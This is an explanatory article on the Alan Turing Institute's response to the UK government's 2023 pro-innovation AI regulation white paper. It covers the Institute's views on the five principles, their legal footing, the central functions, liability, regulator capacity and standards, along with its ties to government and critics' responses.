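# The Alan Turing Institute's response to the UK AI regulation white paper

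## The 2023 white paper and the Institute's place in UK AI policy

On 29 March 2023 the UK government published a white paper on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). A white paper sets out government policy, often before ministers propose a law to Parliament. In this case, the government chose not to create an AI regulator or, at first, an AI law. Existing regulators would deal with AI in their own fields, guided by five common principles, and central government would coordinate the work. The government asked for comments by 21 June 2023 and replied on 6 February 2024.

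The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, broadly supported this approach but wanted changes, including a legal basis for the principles. It had studied how ready regulators were for AI and had written guidance with some of them. It had also worked for years with the departments and regulators whose plans it was judging, and at least one critic therefore found its friendly tone unsurprising.

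### What the government proposed

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in 2023. It built on a July 2022 policy paper, which drew more than 130 responses. Many respondents liked relying on existing regulators but wanted more central coordination than the government had first proposed.

Ministers reasoned that the risk of AI depends on what people use it for. In their view, a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop needs less supervision than a similar one used in medical diagnosis, and the regulators who already know each field can best judge the risk. The government thought that a new regulator for all AI would cause confusion and clash with existing regulators, and that early legislation would burden businesses and make it harder to respond as the technology changed.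 It described AI by two traits rather than giving it a strict legal definition. The first was adaptivity, because systems infer patterns from data in ways that people often cannot easily follow. The second was autonomy, because some systems make decisions without a human's continuing control.

The five principles build on an earlier set from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. In shortened form they are:

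- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work safely, securely and reliably throughout their lives, and the people responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand how the system reaches its decisions, to a degree that suits the risk.
- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
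- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee the AI they supply or use, with clear lines of responsibility from design onwards.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to contest an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

At first the principles would have no legal force. Regulators would apply them using their existing powers, and the government warned that a regulator that tried to enforce a principle beyond those powers might face a legal challenge. Some regulators had already told ministers that they lacked the statutory basis even to consider the principles.

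After a trial period, and "when parliamentary time allows", the government expected to place regulators under a legal duty to have due regard to the principles. A regulator would then have to show that it had taken each principle into account, though it could still conclude that its field needed no action on one of them. Ministers reserved the right not to introduce the duty if the framework worked well without it. The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, argued that even this duty was too weak. He thought a regulator should have to ensure that everyone in its field complies with all the principles, which a duty to have due regard does not clearly require.

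Some tasks need a view of the whole economy, and the government proposed to perform these itself. It set out seven central functions in the white paper:

- monitoring and assessing the framework, and feeding the findings back into it;
- supporting coherent implementation of the principles, for instance with guidance to regulators and help in resolving conflicts between their interpretations;
- assessing risks across sectors, with a register of AI risks for the whole economy;
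- supporting innovators, including through testbeds and regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators help firms to test new products or prepare them for market;
- education and awareness, for businesses and the public;
- horizon scanning, to spot new trends in AI early;
- ensuring interoperability with international regulatory frameworks, so that UK rules work alongside those of other countries.

The executive summary gives a shorter list of six functions, with no separate entry for coherent implementation. That function covers much of what regulators would notice day to day, including finding out which of them lack the remit, powers or skills to apply the principles. The government left open whether an independent body should eventually take over the central functions.

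### How it would work for a recruitment tool

The government invented a company called Good AI Recruitment Limited to show what the framework would mean for a business. One of the company's AI systems reads application forms and shortlists candidates automatically. Such a system may discriminate against groups that employers have rarely selected in the past.

Three existing bodies would be involved. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the Equality Act 2010, so it could investigate a tool that put candidates at a disadvantage because of characteristics such as race or sex. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, so it could examine whether the company handles applicants' data fairly and follows the rules on fully automated decisions. The Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate (EASI) could check whether the company follows the rules for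 recruitment agencies.

All of these powers existed before the white paper. The government proposed to encourage the three to issue joint guidance on fairness, transparency and redress. The guidance could cover what information the company should give applicants and how it should vet its suppliers, detect and reduce bias, and let rejected candidates challenge the result. It could also refer to technical standards, which are agreed and usually voluntary documents on how to build, test or manage something. The company would find it easier to learn what the law requires. A rejected candidate would gain less, because the government said the first, non-statutory stage would create no new rights or routes to redress.

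Two of the three bodies, the EHRC and the ICO, work across the whole economy, so the common description of the UK approach as "sector-based" is a little misleading. Similarly, Florian Ostmann of the Institute told a UK parliamentary committee that he read the white paper as a choice between existing regulators and something new, rather than between sectoral and cross-sectoral regulation.

Several regulators already have authority over the recruitment tool, but some other uses of AI fall outside any regulator's remit. The UK Government gave the example of legal services, where regulators oversee only six specific activities, so an AI system that writes wills or contracts could escape their supervision. It also conceded that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, but judged it premature to regulate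 them specifically.

Sanchez-Graells considered the refusal to create any new authority one of the policy's main weaknesses, perhaps the biggest, and argued that the government's approach would perpetuate these gaps. He asked why the government had recognised the gaps but not already acted to close them. He worried most about public services, where many uses of AI have no regulator or one with a narrow mandate. The central risk function would partly address this, as its staff would look for risks that no regulator covers and suggest remedies. But changing a regulator's legal remit may require an Act of Parliament, and the government did not commit to one.

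### The consultation

The consultation ran for twelve weeks, from 29 March to 21 June 2023. Its 33 questions fell into ten groups:

1. the revised principles
2. the statutory duty to have due regard
3. the central functions
4. monitoring and evaluation
5. regulator capabilities
6. tools for trustworthy AI
7. final thoughts on the overall approach
8. legal responsibility for AI
9. foundation models, which are general AI models that people can adapt to many uses
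10. sandboxes and testbeds

According to the UK Government's official reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), 12 questions offered a fixed set of answers and the other 21 invited free text.

The government worded the first consultation question in two ways. In the body of the white paper, it asked whether making organisations disclose their use of AI would "improve transparency". In the list of questions at the back, it asked whether disclosure would "adequately ensure transparency", which is a much harder test. The government corrected the list on 4 July, after the consultation had closed. The Publishers Association's *UK Government White Paper on AI Regulation PA consultation response* (2023) reproduces the harder version, so at least some respondents answered that one. This makes the majority in favour that the government later reported difficult to interpret.

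The UK Government received 409 written responses, 232 through the online survey and 177 by email. Officials removed 50 duplicates, blanks and pieces of spam, leaving 359. Most came from industry, business, trade unions and trade associations. Individuals were the next largest group, followed by universities, research groups and think tanks. Officials also spoke to 364 people at roundtables, workshops and meetings. The government acknowledged that the written sample might not represent public opinion, and noted that several responses from the creative industries, mostly about copyright, were identical or nearly identical.

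The Alan Turing Institute is not among the 207 respondents listed in Annex B of the government's reply. The Institute took part in the consultation exercise, since the government thanks it in the same document, along with a dozen or so other partners, for helping to organise roundtables and workshops. It may also have submitted written answers, because the annex lists only people and organisations who used the online survey and agreed to publication, and leaves out the 150 emailed submissions that officials analysed.

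The Institute also published its views on the white paper elsewhere. The government missed its own six-month deadline for replying to the consultation by more than four months. In the meantime, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into large language models and asked, among other things, how well the white paper dealt with them. The Alan Turing Institute (2023) submitted written evidence in September. After the government replied to the consultation, Thomas and Krook's *What does the government’s white paper consultation response mean* set out the reaction of the Institute's public policy programme. Two Institute researchers, Alexander Babuta and Christopher Thomas, had also commented while the consultation was open, in the academic article *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023). Four of the article's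 six co-authors worked at universities, and it does not represent the Institute's position.

### The Institute and its ties to government

The Institute is legally an independent charity. The government founded it in 2015 as the national centre for data science, with several universities as founding members, and its remit expanded to include AI in 2017. Its main funder is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) records that EPSRC awarded it £100 million over five years in spring 2024. EPSRC is part of UK Research and Innovation, which DSIT sponsors, so the Institute's core funding comes indirectly from the department that consulted on the white paper.

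The timing is also awkward, because the Institute was commenting on government policy while its main public funder was assessing it. Before the 2024 award, the Institute had relied on short-term core funding, and the award followed a five-yearly review. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) is dated September 2023, the month the Institute gave evidence to the Lords, and the panel's chair signed it off that December. This does not show that money influenced the Institute's advice, but it is a reason to look closely at where the Institute agreed and disagreed with ministers.

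The Alan Turing Institute's ties to government went beyond funding. It describes itself as a trusted adviser to government and lists partnerships with the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5. It wrote guidance on AI ethics for the public sector with the Office for AI, which also collected responses to the consultation. It worked with the ICO on guidance about explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. A companion workbook, which appears in the AI Standards Hub's *Official policy proposals and consultations*, uses an AI recruitment tool as its example. The Institute also produced a report on AI in financial services for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates that industry, and it leads the AI Standards Hub with funding from DSIT.

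The white paper refers to much of this work. The government cited the Institute on the risks to human rights, presented the ICO guidance as good practice and included the Standards Hub in its plans. In a footnote on regulators' skills, it even cited the Institute's 2022 report *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* to support a statement about what "our research" had found. The Institute also had a practical stake in the outcome. The government asked in the consultation which existing organisations should deliver the central functions, and the Institute was an obvious candidate for some of that work because it already focused on regulators and standards.

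Comparing early reactions to the white paper, Sanchez-Graells described the Institute as "closely linked to the development of the policy". He wrote that the Public Law Project, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Royal Statistical Society had criticised the white paper's lack of ambition to varying degrees, while the Turing Institute, "as could be expected", had been more positive. Sanchez-Graells was himself a critic of the white paper. He co-wrote *Response to the UK’s March 2023 White Paper*, a University of Bristol submission that rejects the government's claim to have found a balanced and proportionate model.

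Sanchez-Graells was largely right about the link between the Institute and the white paper. Thomas and Krook state that the Institute's 2022 research informed the government's approach to regulator capacity. Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. The white paper cited the Institute's research, but it also cited research by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The Institute helped with the roundtables, but so did the Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the critics on Sanchez-Graells's list. The firm evidence concerns regulator capacity, explainability and standards. It does not show that the Institute contributed to the decisions critics objected to most, which were to do without a new regulator and to delay legislation.

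His "as could be expected" also implies that the ties explain the praise. The evidence for that is mixed. On 6 June 2023, with two weeks of the consultation left, the Alan Turing Institute publicised a survey in which more than 60% of the British public supported "laws and regulations" to guide the use of AI. This finding was unhelpful to ministers, who wanted to hold off on both. In its evidence to the Lords that September, the Institute urged the government to prioritise putting the principles on a statutory footing.

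## What the Institute said about the principles, their legal force and the central functions

The Alan Turing Institute responded to the government's consultation on the white paper, but its response does not seem to be publicly available. The best guide to it is the written evidence the Institute gave to the Lords inquiry in September 2023. There the Institute mentioned one request from its response, that the government clarify who is liable when AI causes harm and coordinate with other countries on the question.

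In the same evidence, the Institute repeated three recommendations on the white paper. It wanted a clear plan for central coordination, shared expertise, and priority for putting the five principles on a statutory footing. These may come from its consultation response or from a news item about the white paper's publication, which is the only source linked on that page of the evidence. The Institute also quoted its "original response" as praising a "principle-based, sectoral approach", and that line could come from either source too.

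Florian Ostmann, the Institute's head of AI governance and regulatory innovation, appeared before the same inquiry on 17 October. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records him saying that the Institute had responded in writing and had "broadly welcomed" the government's approach. He may have meant its written evidence to the Lords rather than its consultation response.

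The Lords evidence dates from about three months after the consultation closed. It specifically concerns large language models, so it probably gives them more weight than the consultation response did. Twenty-seven people contributed to it, and some of its boldest proposals appear far from the main recommendations.

The Institute had also commented on the July 2022 policy paper and believed the government had listened. It was pleased that ministers had since added "trustworthy" to the qualities they wanted the framework to have, tied the fairness principle to the Equality Act 2010 and the Human Rights Act 1998, and accepted the need for a central function. The Institute cannot take sole credit for the central function, since many respondents in 2022 wanted more central coordination. These changes may partly explain the Institute's friendly tone in 2023.

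### The case for existing regulators

Ostmann gave the Communications and Digital Committee two reasons for relying on existing regulators. One was that a good deal of existing law applies to AI, even though Parliament did not write it with AI in mind. The other was the government's argument that risks depend on context, so using a large language model to write poetry carries different risks from using one to recommend medical treatment.

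The Institute added in its written evidence that different regulators can draw on their own expertise to come up with different solutions. It cited the article by Roberts and colleagues for this point. The two Institute researchers who co-wrote the article also contributed to the evidence.

The trade association techUK, which has around 1,000 member companies, took much the same view. Its representative, Katherine Holden, told the Lords committee that regulators understand the rules in their own fields and can see where the gaps are. Her conditions were that regulators get more money and that the central function keep them consistent.

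Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, accepted that regulating AI close to the point of use has many advantages, but he doubted that the UK was ready to do it. He thought the approach needed regulators with enough resources and powers, coverage of every area where AI matters, and good coordination. His organisation's research suggested that the UK lacked these. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) made 18 recommendations to strengthen the government's plans.

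His colleague Fran Bennett illustrated the problem with coverage using tools that sort job candidates, the same kind of tool the government had chosen to show how well its framework would work. Her statement appears in the Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023), the record of a meeting of a cross-party parliamentary group on AI. Bennett pointed out that no regulator for recruitment as a whole would be responsible for making sure that such tools are safe and fair. A rejected candidate could fall back on equality and data protection law, but she considered both weakly enforced.

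The two institutes were closer than their public reputations suggest. Ostmann told the committee that he, too, thought the approach "demanding in its conditions for success". The institutes differed mainly over how much the unmet conditions should count against the plan. Carnegie UK (2023), a charitable foundation, went further and rejected both the sector-by-sector approach and the government's decision to wait and see. It had earlier devised the model behind the Online Safety Bill, which has a regulator enforce a duty of care set out in law.

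Large language models make the Institute's case harder to defend. Ostmann thought that the reasons for using existing regulators still applied to these models. In its written evidence, however, the Institute argued that nobody can predict the risk of every possible use of a foundation model, so regulating only the high-risk uses is impractical. Even a use that looks harmless may help someone do harm. If that is right, knowing whether a model is writing poems or recommending drugs is not enough to judge its risk, because the same model can do both.

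Regulators usually specify the outcome they want for consumers and let companies choose the technology. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), for example, acts against fake customer reviews regardless of how they were produced. Ostmann thought this approach worked less well when a regulator could not tell how a system worked or how its developer had built it. The Institute concluded that regulation by sector was necessary but insufficient, which is why it put so much emphasis on the central functions.

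### A legal basis for the principles

The Turing Institute does not seem to have objected to the five principles themselves, but it complained about their legal force because the government had announced no date for the duty to have due regard to them. Some other respondents wanted more principles, including the Open Data Institute (ODI), which asked for a sixth on data.

The Alan Turing Institute expected regulators to interpret the principles differently because their mandates and powers differ. The fairness principle covers both discrimination and market outcomes, so an equality regulator and a competition regulator could mean different things by "fair" when assessing the same chatbot. The developer might then face requirements that conflict or leave gaps.

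The Institute also feared regulatory arbitrage, in which firms choose the easiest regulatory path. This seems a weaker argument than the one about inconsistency, because a company's line of business usually determines who regulates it. Arbitrage is more plausible for a general-purpose product, whose maker has some choice in how to describe it and which markets to enter first.

It is less clear that a statutory footing would solve the problem, because regulators with a duty to have due regard to the principles would still interpret them for themselves. The Institute said that a statutory footing would give regulators "the appropriate powers and mandates" to make rules for large language models, but a duty to consider the principles does not by itself give them any new power over companies. The Institute did not say in the Lords evidence whether it wanted the government's proposed duty sooner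 or a stronger law.

Birtwistle called the duty "very minimalistic" and said that some regulators privately doubted it would affect their decisions. He suggested making regulators report to Parliament, with objectives or measurements to show whether they were putting the principles into practice. *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper*, the University of Bristol submission by Charlesworth, Fotheringham and colleagues (2023), similarly argued that such limited legislation would not equip regulators to enforce the principles and would lead to fragmentation and uncertainty.

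David Leslie, the Institute's director of ethics and responsible innovation research, offered a better argument for legislation at the cross-party group's meeting on 13 June 2023, eight days before the consultation closed. He did not present it as the Institute's position. Leslie objected that the government treated the five principles as if they were all alike, when some already have law behind them and others do not:

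| Principle | Existing legal basis, according to Leslie |
|---|---|
| Safety | A wide range of laws that protect people in high-impact or safety-critical settings |
| Fairness | The Equality Act and the Human Rights Act |
| Transparency | No comparable basis |
| Accountability and governance | No comparable basis |
| Contestability and redress | No comparable basis |

On this account, regulators could start work on fairness and safety under existing laws, while Parliament concentrated on the other three principles. Leslie mentioned a private member's bill from Lord Clement-Jones that would have required public authorities to log what their systems do and to assess the likely impact beforehand. Leslie's division is slightly too simple, because data protection law already gives people some protection when a company makes a fully automated decision about them. But it gives ministers something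 more definite to legislate for than a general duty. The Big Innovation Centre reports that Antony Walker of techUK made a similar observation at the same meeting, saying that the law defines some of the principles quite well but not others.

### The central functions

The Institute liked the idea of central functions but thought the government had said too little about them. In its evidence to the Lords, it asked for more information on the functions' powers and independence, how the government would deliver them, and how they would interact with regulators.

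Ostmann said that without good coordination, two regulators might both try to regulate the same risk, or each might assume that the other was dealing with it. He wanted each risk to have a clear owner, which the government's proposed central risk function could help to establish.

At a roundtable the Institute held as part of the consultation, regulators said they found it very difficult to share information with one another. If one regulator investigates a system, another with an interest in the same system may never see the results. Ostmann thought legislation could probably fix this fairly easily. He also wanted regulators to agree on what they ask companies to disclose, since it would be inefficient for each to approach companies with its own set of questions.

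The Institute wanted the central function to have enough power to resolve conflicts and uncertainties between regulators. This went further than the government's offer to help with such conflicts, and the Institute did not explain where the power would come from. Parliament gives many regulators their duties by statute. A team in a government department can advise them, but it cannot simply tell them to set those duties aside. Sulabh Soral of Deloitte, reporting the views of his firm's regulatory specialists, told the June meeting that regulators have different charters and performance targets and could not coordinate without a statutory obligation. If that is right, the central function the Institute wanted would need legislation, and a law that only put the principles on a statutory footing would not be enough.

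A central function with real power would also need some independence from ministers, who could otherwise use it to steer regulators that are meant to be independent. In arguing for independence, the Institute raised the narrower worry of a conflict of interest, because the government proposed both to run the framework and to judge whether it was working. Ostmann added that regulators had asked for independence when the Institute interviewed them for its 2022 report.

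The Turing Institute had asked only for the function to be "appropriately independent", and two organisations that disagreed about the white paper both went at least as far. Holden told the Communications and Digital Committee that members of techUK, which supported the white paper, wanted a body that would report almost directly to Parliament and carry on with its work whatever happened at the next election. She admitted that this would cost more and take up parliamentary time. Birtwistle, whose research institute doubted the white paper, could not see many disadvantages to such a body.

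Sanchez-Graells, who wanted a new regulator, asked how the central functions could work outside a clearly defined, durable and adequately resourced institution. The Institute never explained why a central function with enough expertise, independence and power would be better than a new regulator. Its best reply would probably be that the function would coordinate regulators without supervising companies itself, which would avoid some of the duplication that ministers feared.

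The Institute also insisted that the function should have access to a range of expertise. Roger Taylor, an adviser to the consultancy Accenture, was blunter at the June meeting. He thought the government had described the central functions very well but was "hopelessly optimistic" to expect generalist civil servants to perform them. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four large regulators work together, sounded happier. In its July response, the DRCF (2023) welcomed the government's recognition that regulators need to coordinate closely.

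### Liability along the supply chain

Liability is the only subject the Institute expressly traced back to its consultation response. One company may train a foundation model, another may adapt it for a particular purpose, and a third may use the result to serve its customers. When something goes wrong, each can blame the others. The Institute called this a "many hands" problem and warned that responsibility could fall on a party unable to anticipate or prevent the harm.

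Ostmann gave the example of a bank whose customer service chatbot relies on a model like the one behind ChatGPT. The Financial Conduct Authority can hold the bank responsible for the chatbot, but the model's developer will often be outside its remit. The bank is supposed to check that the system meets the rules, and may need to know how the model was built and what data the developer used. The developer may not want to share this. Ostmann noted that the draft EU AI Act would require developers to pass on this kind of information, and thought similar transparency or reporting requirements might be useful in the UK.

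Birtwistle made the same point about medicine. If a company builds a medical device on a foundation model, the medicines regulator can ask the developer to ensure the model does not discriminate when used in medical devices, but cannot make the developer fix it for everybody else. The Institute likewise criticised the government for intervening only when someone puts a model to use, because some problems begin much earlier, for instance with badly labelled training data.

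The Institute mostly asked only for liability to be clarified and did not say how to divide it. But in an answer about unintended consequences, near the end of its discussion of UK regulation, it suggested holding the producers of large base models "legally responsible for their outputs and impacts". This is much more radical than anything in its main recommendations. Leslie had used almost the same words in June, before the consultation closed, when he argued that the government was wrong to treat the private sector as a single block and that the biggest technology companies should face stricter control. The proposal had looked like a personal view then, but by September it was in the Institute's evidence, though not in its summary.

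### Sandboxes with several regulators

The government already planned to support regulatory sandboxes. The Institute wanted those for large language models to involve several regulators from different sectors, since one model may be used in banking, health care and education at once. It hoped these sandboxes would also get regulators used to cooperating. A review led by Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had already recommended a multi-regulator sandbox, and the DRCF had noted the recommendation in its plan of work for 2023–24.

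Sanchez-Graells had criticised the Vallance proposal in detail, and his objections apply to the Institute's version too. He did not see why every regulator should take part in a trial when some would have no project in their field. He also asked how regulators with conflicting duties would reach a joint decision, and whether they would vote. He argued that many regulators lacked the staff and money the sandbox would need, and that the companies might know far more about the technology than the officials supervising them. He preferred a sandbox run by a single AI authority, which would bring in the relevant regulator for each project.

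Taylor thought sandboxes were helpful but saw a different problem with them. A company that enters one has to show the regulator its secrets and hope that the regulator does not tell it to stop, which he called "just not a very good bet". The Institute did not discuss why a company would volunteer. A sandbox with several regulators might be a worse bet, because any one of them could object.

### Foreign rules, misuse and the environment

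The Institute doubted that the UK could benefit much from lighter rules if its companies also had to satisfy the EU's. A British firm that sells in both markets might have to comply twice. If meeting the stricter EU requirements were enough to satisfy UK regulators as well, most such firms would probably follow the EU rules everywhere and never use the flexibility that ministers were offering. The Institute said it was unclear whether the government had assessed these costs. Taylor thought that companies would not bother with Britain if its requirements were different. The argument applies most strongly to exporters and much less to firms that sell only in the UK.

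Deliberate misuse was a more basic gap. The Institute thought the government had designed its framework mainly for unintended harm, where it makes sense to decide who is responsible and hold them to account. Accountability does little to stop a group that is planning an attack and already expects to go to prison if caught. Ostmann added that regulators mostly deal with organisations, whereas anyone at home can use ChatGPT or download an open-source model. He thought other kinds of law would have to deal with malicious users, so better coordination between regulators would not close this gap.

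The Institute's request on the environment was its vaguest, because it did not propose a specific rule or say which regulator should be in charge. None of the five principles concerns the environment, and the Institute wanted regulation to encourage more attention to it as models grow larger and more common. It pointed to the energy needed to train them, and to the water and raw materials that data centres and hardware require. But it noted that developers can reuse a trained model many times, which spreads out the energy used to train it, and it expected the carbon footprint of language models to fall as researchers found ways to reduce it.

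## What the Institute said about regulator capacity and standards

The government was relying on regulators to understand AI, and the Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* had already examined whether they did. It came out in July 2022, the same month as the policy paper that preceded the white paper. The Office for AI commissioned the research, and a working group of regulators convened by the ICO gave feedback throughout.

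Aitken, Leslie, Ostmann and colleagues (2022) interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and in different fields. They also set out to build a survey to track how ready every UK regulator was for AI, but found that there was no single list of regulators. According to a summary of the research by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they had to compile their own list, which ranged from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, which registers people who shoe horses. The findings are based largely on regulators' views of themselves, so they are a better guide to what regulators found hard than to how badly any one of them was doing.

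### Three levels of readiness

Regulators of every size reported gaps. Many had only just started to think about AI, and they had similar complaints about skills, money, leadership and coordination. The researchers sorted the gaps into three levels, and the Alan Turing Institute used the same three in its evidence to the Lords. The white paper's example of a tool that shortlists job candidates can illustrate them:

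- Individuals: the skills and attitudes of the people who work for a regulator. An investigator at the equality regulator may not know how to test whether the tool discriminates.
- Organisations: a regulator's culture, resources and ways of passing on knowledge. If its only AI specialist leaves, the next investigation may have to start from nothing.
- Wider systems: things that no regulator controls alone, such as education and cooperation between public bodies. If universities train too few people who can test such a tool, every regulator will struggle to hire one.

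The second level caused the most concern. According to Gilbert + Tobin, regulators largely blamed their organisational problems on a lack of strong senior leadership. This complicates the later argument about funding, because a grant that pays for a data scientist cannot make senior staff act on their findings.

The researchers also found that most regulators had little experience of using AI themselves, although the CMA had built machine-learning tools to spot possible breaches of consumer law. They thought this inexperience put a regulator's credibility at risk, because it would be telling companies how to use a technology that it did not use itself.

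### A shared hub for regulators

The Institute's main recommendation was an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub, which regulators would join voluntarily. The hub would train their staff, build AI tools for them to share, map risks, look for gaps in regulation and help regulators share experts. The Institute pointed to PEReN, a French centre that supplies data science expertise to the regulators of digital platforms.

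The regulators interviewed all opposed a single AI regulator for the whole economy. They had an obvious interest in doing so, as a new regulator might well have taken over some of their work. But they also opposed a coordinating unit inside central government, because it might threaten their independence. Ministers used the research to argue for central coordination, then proposed to run the central functions from government, at least at first, which was close to what the regulators had opposed.

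The Alan Turing Institute wanted the hub to be based at a politically independent centre of excellence in AI, with links to researchers in Britain and abroad. The Institute fits this description very well and could reasonably expect to be offered the role. The idea also had support outside the Institute, as regulators told the researchers that they saw academic institutions as a "safe space" for open discussion.

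Gilbert + Tobin objected instead that the remedy was "modestly incremental", although the firm found the description of the problem compelling. It objected partly because a hub for regulators would leave out ministers, who have to settle the larger political questions about AI. The objection seems fair, but the Office for AI had asked for a study of regulators.

### New work without new money

By September 2023 the Institute was complaining more specifically that the government expected regulators to identify AI risks, write and enforce guidance, and keep checking whether it worked, but had allocated no new funding for this work. It thought smaller regulators would struggle most. Larger ones had already been building expertise, as Ofcom, the communications regulator, had done ahead of the Online Safety Bill.

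Regulators had also raised the need for money at the Institute's roundtable during the consultation. Ostmann told the Communications and Digital Committee that this need "came out very strongly" there.

The Institute wrote only that the government should consider new funding, and it did not suggest an amount. Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the committee that Britain spends tens of millions of pounds a year on each of the regulators that people trust to keep planes, medicines and food safe, and that ministers should plan to spend on that scale for AI. Holden of techUK agreed that this was roughly the right amount.

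The Institute also suggested a shared team of experts from several disciplines that regulators could draw on when they lacked the skills. The case for this is strongest for small regulators. Holden counted more than 95 regulators in the UK, and some had not yet thought about what AI meant for them. The Farriers Registration Council, for example, probably does not need its own AI specialist, but it might occasionally need to borrow one. Specialists are also hard to recruit and keep, as the interviewees in 2022 pointed out, so regulators that each tried to hire their own would compete for the same people.

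Each regulator would still need some knowledge of AI even with a pooled team, because its staff must recognise that a problem involves AI before they call the experts. This is presumably why Holden wanted everyone to have at least a baseline understanding. The Institute did not say in its evidence who would set priorities if several regulators wanted the team at once. In 2022 it had insisted that shared resources should benefit regulators of all sizes, but a large regulator with an urgent case would be difficult to turn away.

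Judging by staff numbers from 2024, the Institute seems to have been right to worry. When regulators published their AI plans that year, the medicines regulator (MHRA), which the government had used as an example of recruitment, reported having about three full-time staff working on AI as a medical device and expected to have 7.5 within twelve months. The trade association techUK thought this was highly unlikely to meet growing demand. It was also concerned about the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which had said it lacked the capacity for its new work.

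Others have since made similar requests. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* called for significantly more funding, expertise and powers for existing regulators, and said they might also need some shared capacity.

### Powers that money cannot buy

Ostmann also said that regulators have different legal powers. Only some can make their own rules. Members of the DRCF are quite well placed to demand information from companies, but other regulators have limited powers to do so. Without the right to see a company's test results, even a regulator with excellent engineers could learn very little. Some regulators also have to go to court to enforce their decisions, which makes it hard for them to act quickly.

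Holden was less worried, telling the Communications and Digital Committee that many regulators already had enough powers to oversee large language models. She mentioned the ICO's preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over its chatbot, and wanted a detailed central review of the risks before anyone gave regulators more powers. Birtwistle replied that perhaps five or six regulators, mostly digital ones, had enough powers and dozens of others did not. Holden's main examples were the ICO and the CMA, which are surely among Birtwistle's five or six, so the two disagreed less than it sounds.

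Ostmann mentioned a proposal for companies to register their large language models in a database, perhaps a government one, and to report the models' capabilities and any incidents. Regulators with weak powers could then look up the information they needed. In its written evidence, the Institute also discussed licensing developers, but considered registration more feasible in the near term. Making either scheme compulsory would probably require legislation.

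Later experience supports Ostmann's distinction between capacity and powers. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has plenty of technical skill but relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute therefore called in July 2026 for a dedicated regulator that could set conditions for the public release of models and compel developers to give access to them. In October 2023, Birtwistle had told the Lords that the Ada Lovelace Institute had no settled view on whether a new body was necessary.

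### A tool for measuring readiness

In February 2024 Thomas and Krook announced that the Institute was updating its 2022 research to create a self-assessment tool for regulators. The tool would reflect what the white paper expected of regulators and cover large language models in detail.

The result appears to be *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool*, a report and an Excel workbook. A regulator can quickly summarise its overall capability, or look in more detail at particular stages of regulation or individual activities. Different staff can use different levels, so a chief executive might fill in the summary while an enforcement team examines its own work.

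It is not clear how many regulators have used the self-assessment tool. Regulators also have a reason to score themselves too low if they want a larger budget, or too high if they fear criticism. The tool is probably more useful for planning inside a regulator than for comparing regulators.

### What standards can do

The Institute saw technical standards as another way to help regulators with limited resources. A recruitment company, for example, cannot tell from the white paper's transparency principle what to record about its AI system. A standard could list the facts to record, such as the system's purpose, training data and known weaknesses, and specify who should receive them. An independent auditor could then check the company's records and issue a certificate.

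Ostmann told the Lords committee that a well-functioning system of standards and certification would take a lot of the burden off regulators, who could rely on the certificates. But regulators first have to find out which standards matter in their field and judge whether a given certificate means much, which smaller regulators may also struggle to do.

The Institute leads the AI Standards Hub partly to help with this. Its partners in the Hub are the British Standards Institution, the UK's national standards body, and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's measurement standards. The Hub runs a searchable database of standards, holds events, offers training and publishes research. It launched in October 2022 with a six-month pilot, for which DSIT provided about £1.3 million.

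In September 2023 the Alan Turing Institute reported that the Hub had identified 345 standards. That total includes standards that are still in development and others that are relevant to AI but not specific to it. None specifically addressed large language models or other foundation models.

Small firms and civil society groups also had little part in writing standards. At roundtables before the AI Standards Hub's launch, participants said they did not know what standards were in development and lacked the time and money to get involved. One person interviewed for *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023) complained of "very boring documents" and no help for newcomers. Companies that can afford to send people to meetings will therefore have more say over what standards contain.

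More standards exist now. The best known is probably ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 on how an organisation should manage its AI. Companies can be certified as following it, but the certificate covers their management and does not guarantee that any particular system is fair or safe. DSIT has since found that many organisations, especially smaller ones, struggle to navigate the new standards and frameworks, and in November 2024 it consulted on a simpler self-assessment tool for businesses. In the Paris Peace Forum's *AI Standards Hub* (2025), the Institute still described the field as difficult to navigate. Measurement has attracted more money. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, reported a government investment of £10.5 million in a centre to develop practical tools for assessing AI risks.

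Companies can ignore a voluntary standard, and the most careless companies are the most likely to do so. The Institute acknowledged a similar problem with voluntary safety protocols, saying they were quicker to introduce than regulation but insufficient on their own. It suggested that the government could require companies to audit their models, assess their likely impact and reduce bias. Even in a compulsory audit, an auditor who can only send questions to a model and read the answers will learn less than one who can examine its components.

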